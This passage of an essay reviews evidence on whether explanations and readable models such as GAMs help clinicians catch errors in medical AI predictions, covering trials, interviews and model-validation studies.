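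Wrong predictions hardly changed the doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. But without AI, the doctors put the correct disease first only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise protects people from wrong predictions, because a larger share of the students than of the doctors were right only when the AI was right. Written explanations had one benefit for the doctors, whose confidence matched their accuracy better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI).

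Whether doctors see the AI's answer before or after giving their own may also matter. In the group with written explanations, the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Asking doctors to commit to a diagnosis first is therefore a sensible precaution, but average final accuracy was about the same in both orders, so this experiment doesn't show that it improves decisions overall.

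Even doctors trained to evaluate AI advice can reason less well when it contains errors. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in which all 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases with AI advice. Those who received advice with errors in three cases averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only accurate advice. In one case, the faulty advice supported the wrong diagnosis by citing a muscle test whose results the doctors had never received. Because every doctor took the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

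*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports a more favourable result, that visual annotations helped clinicians make better decisions. It also reports that clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by trusting wrong advice. So if the model is usually right, an explanation that persuades clinicians to accept correct advice could be useful even if it doesn't expose wrong advice.

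The trials from 2025 and 2026 mostly reinforce the earlier finding that explanations do not reliably protect against errors. The effect also depended on who was using the model. All of these trials tested explanations or advice from opaque systems, mostly for images. None gave doctors a GAM or a point score, so the best evidence on how readable models affect decisions still comes from people estimating apartment prices. A doctor who reads a GAM sees the actual calculation, which might be more useful than a heat map.

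### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians generally say they want explanations. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and doctors three kinds of explanation for a deep network that predicts whether a ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. An attribution scored each measurement's contribution to the prediction. A counterfactual showed which measurements would have to change to move the patient out of the highest-risk group, and a rule listed conditions sufficient for the prediction.

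Participants rated how much they agreed that an explanation had increased their trust, on a scale from −2 to +2. The average was 0.54 for attributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also led them to make the most changes to their own lists of the patient's most important measurements. About 77% preferred to see only the top few contributions, but a short list can hide the rare findings that sometimes matter most.

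Greater trust in a model is good only if its predictions are reliable. Brown and colleagues based all five cases on patients the network rated among the riskiest 5%, and they did not test whether anyone could recognize a wrong prediction. Their results can guide the design of a screen, but they don't show that attributions improve care.

In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez report a questionnaire answered by 41 health professionals. The respondents ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether they trusted an AI system, but they still consistently asked for explanations.

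Singapore General Hospital has used CARES-ML since 2023 to predict which surgical patients will die within 30 days or need more than 24 hours in intensive care. Thai (2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and doctors who had used it. They thought it was promising for ambiguous cases, but that its generic risk estimates added little to their own judgement in routine ones. They complained that nobody had told them clearly what to do with a result. They also trusted it less because its inputs were opaque and they had seen little evidence that it improved outcomes.

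A readable model would solve only some of these problems. The hospital could publish the inputs without changing the model, and a nurse could not tell from a GAM's curves whether to book an intensive-care bed. CURB65 comes with advice on whom to consider sending home, and that advice may explain its popularity as much as its simple arithmetic does. Interviews at one hospital can't establish how common these views are, but they identify obstacles that would not show up in a laboratory experiment.

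Mingels (2026) found a similar gap between developers and users in a new analysis of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance measures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on a result within their existing work. The clinicians' trust depended largely on institutions, and they reported little legal or organizational support for dealing with errors. A doctor may reasonably not want to inspect a model's curves if a competent hospital committee has already done so.

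### What patients gain

Patients and doctors may want different explanations. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that doctors and people standing in for patients both valued explanations of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were more satisfied than the doctors with counterfactual explanations, such as "the predicted risk would be lower if your blood pressure were 20 points lower". However, the stand-ins were stating preferences about an imagined situation, and real patients who have just received a diagnosis might respond differently.

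Risk models also can't easily satisfy this preference. A GAM can show exactly how blood pressure changes a prediction, but lowering a patient's blood pressure may not change the real risk by that amount. A patient could easily take the counterfactual as medical advice. Given the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, such an explanation would have implied that having asthma made a patient safer.

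The format of an explanation can matter more than the method that produced it. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* tested explanations on the public and on medical students. At first, people seemed to understand and trust SHAP explanations less than those from a simpler method called Occlusion-1. When the researchers separated text from charts, the only clear difference was between Occlusion-1 in text and SHAP in a chart, so people may just have preferred text. Xu and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about that preference, since written explanations misled the public most.

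Patients can also use explanations to contest a decision. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* describes a proposal by Ploug and Holm that patients should be able to learn how a system used their personal data, how it might be biased, how well it performs and how large a part it played in the decision. A hospital could provide most of this information for an opaque model that it has tested properly. With a readable model, patients could also check the calculation itself. For example, a patient whose record wrongly lists kidney disease could see how many points the error added. With an opaque model, the hospital could instead correct the record and run the model again.

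None of these studies measured whether patients lived longer or recovered better because a model was readable. The Taiwanese trial of ECG warnings measured deaths but compared warnings with no warnings, so it can't show whether an equally accurate readable model would have prevented more or fewer deaths.

### Finding faults before a hospital uses the model

Defenders of readable models can accept nearly all these results because, they argue, the main benefit comes before deployment, when experts examine a model and repair it. Caruana and colleagues want models that people can validate and edit as well as understand, and the asthma term is their best example. On this view, doctors don't need to read the curves at the bedside.

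Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) argue in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* that doctors often lack time to verify an explanation for every patient, but could validate a transparent model once and then use its predictions. They tested whether doctors can do this with a GA2M that predicted death in intensive care.

Twelve doctors at a German hospital watched a ten-minute video about the method and then examined eight of the model's graphs. Four showed the effect of one predictor and four showed the effect of a pair, and half of each kind conflicted with medical knowledge. The doctors read values from the graphs correctly 91% of the time. They also correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the graphs, such as whether risk rises when a patient takes more than 15 breaths a minute.

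Guessing would score 50% on the statements, so 83% is roughly what doctors would score if they knew two-thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. That is respectable after ten minutes of instruction, but a reviewer who misreads one statement in six could miss a fault. The doctors usually felt certain they understood the graphs, which suggests some overconfidence. They had most trouble with jagged curves, weak effects and strange values at the extremes.

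The doctors agreed about which graphs to keep only about as much as they would have by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.01 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.10). Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors had different standards. Some kept many graphs and planned to treat the model's output with caution, while others kept only those that matched their medical knowledge. If only one doctor edited the model, which patients it rated as high-risk could therefore depend on the doctor.

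This is a serious problem for the idea of validating a model once, but the test was harder than a real review should be. The doctors worked alone, and the team left out the error bars and the number of patients behind each part of a curve. A committee with that information might agree more often, because its members could discuss whether a strange dip reflected a treatment, a recording error or a few unusual patients, but the study didn't test this.

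Making the model short enough to review also reduced its discrimination. With 714 predictors, the GA2M had an AUC of 0.872, about the same as the best neural network's 0.870. The version for doctors used 34 predictors and 34 pairs, and its AUC was 0.850. The loss of 0.022 is as large as many of the gains that people cite in favour of opaque models. Even the shorter version had 68 graphs, of which the doctors reviewed only eight.

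Examples of faults people have found are more encouraging than the doctors' votes. While studying the graphs, Hegselmann and colleagues noticed implausible measurements and removed 157 of them from the data. In the same way, Caruana and colleagues found heart rates recorded as zero. An EBM that predicts readmission to intensive care still ranked patients about as well as gradient boosting after doctors removed its questionable parts.

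Developers can also find faults without a readable model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care that used many variables from hospital records. On closer inspection, a visit from a priest turned out to be a strong predictor of imminent death. The prediction could go wrong if a hospital changed how it arranged such visits. As with the blood-pressure drugs in the hypertension model, a list of influential predictors could be enough to expose this kind of fault.

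Another approach is to summarize an opaque model with a readable one. In *Improving Clinical Translation of Machine Learning Approaches Through Clinician-Tailored Visual Displays*, Wongvibulsin, Wu and Zeger (2020) trained a random forest on 382 heart patients to predict sudden cardiac death, then fitted a small decision tree to the forest's predictions. The tree had eight leaves and reproduced 88% of the variation in those predictions. The team designed it for clinicians but did not test whether it helped them.

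The tree first splits patients by whether they have been in hospital with heart failure. The table of patients lists such a stay for 19 of the 75 people who had the outcome and for none of the other 307. A count of zero is surprising in a group with such weak hearts, and it may mean that the records captured these hospital stays differently for the two groups. Because the summary shows this predictor first, a cardiologist can question it immediately. But the remaining 12% of the variation could include a fault that the tree doesn't show.

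These cases show that reading a model can expose serious faults, but people publish successes more often than reviews that found nothing or removed a harmless curve. A fair experiment would plant known faults in a set of patient records and train a GA2M and a boosted model on them. Each team of doctors and analysts would get one of the two models at random, and teams with the boosted model would also get SHAP values and partial dependence plots. All teams would have the same amount of time. The researchers could then measure how many planted faults each team found, how many sound patterns it removed by mistake, and how well the repaired models predicted risk in records without the faults.
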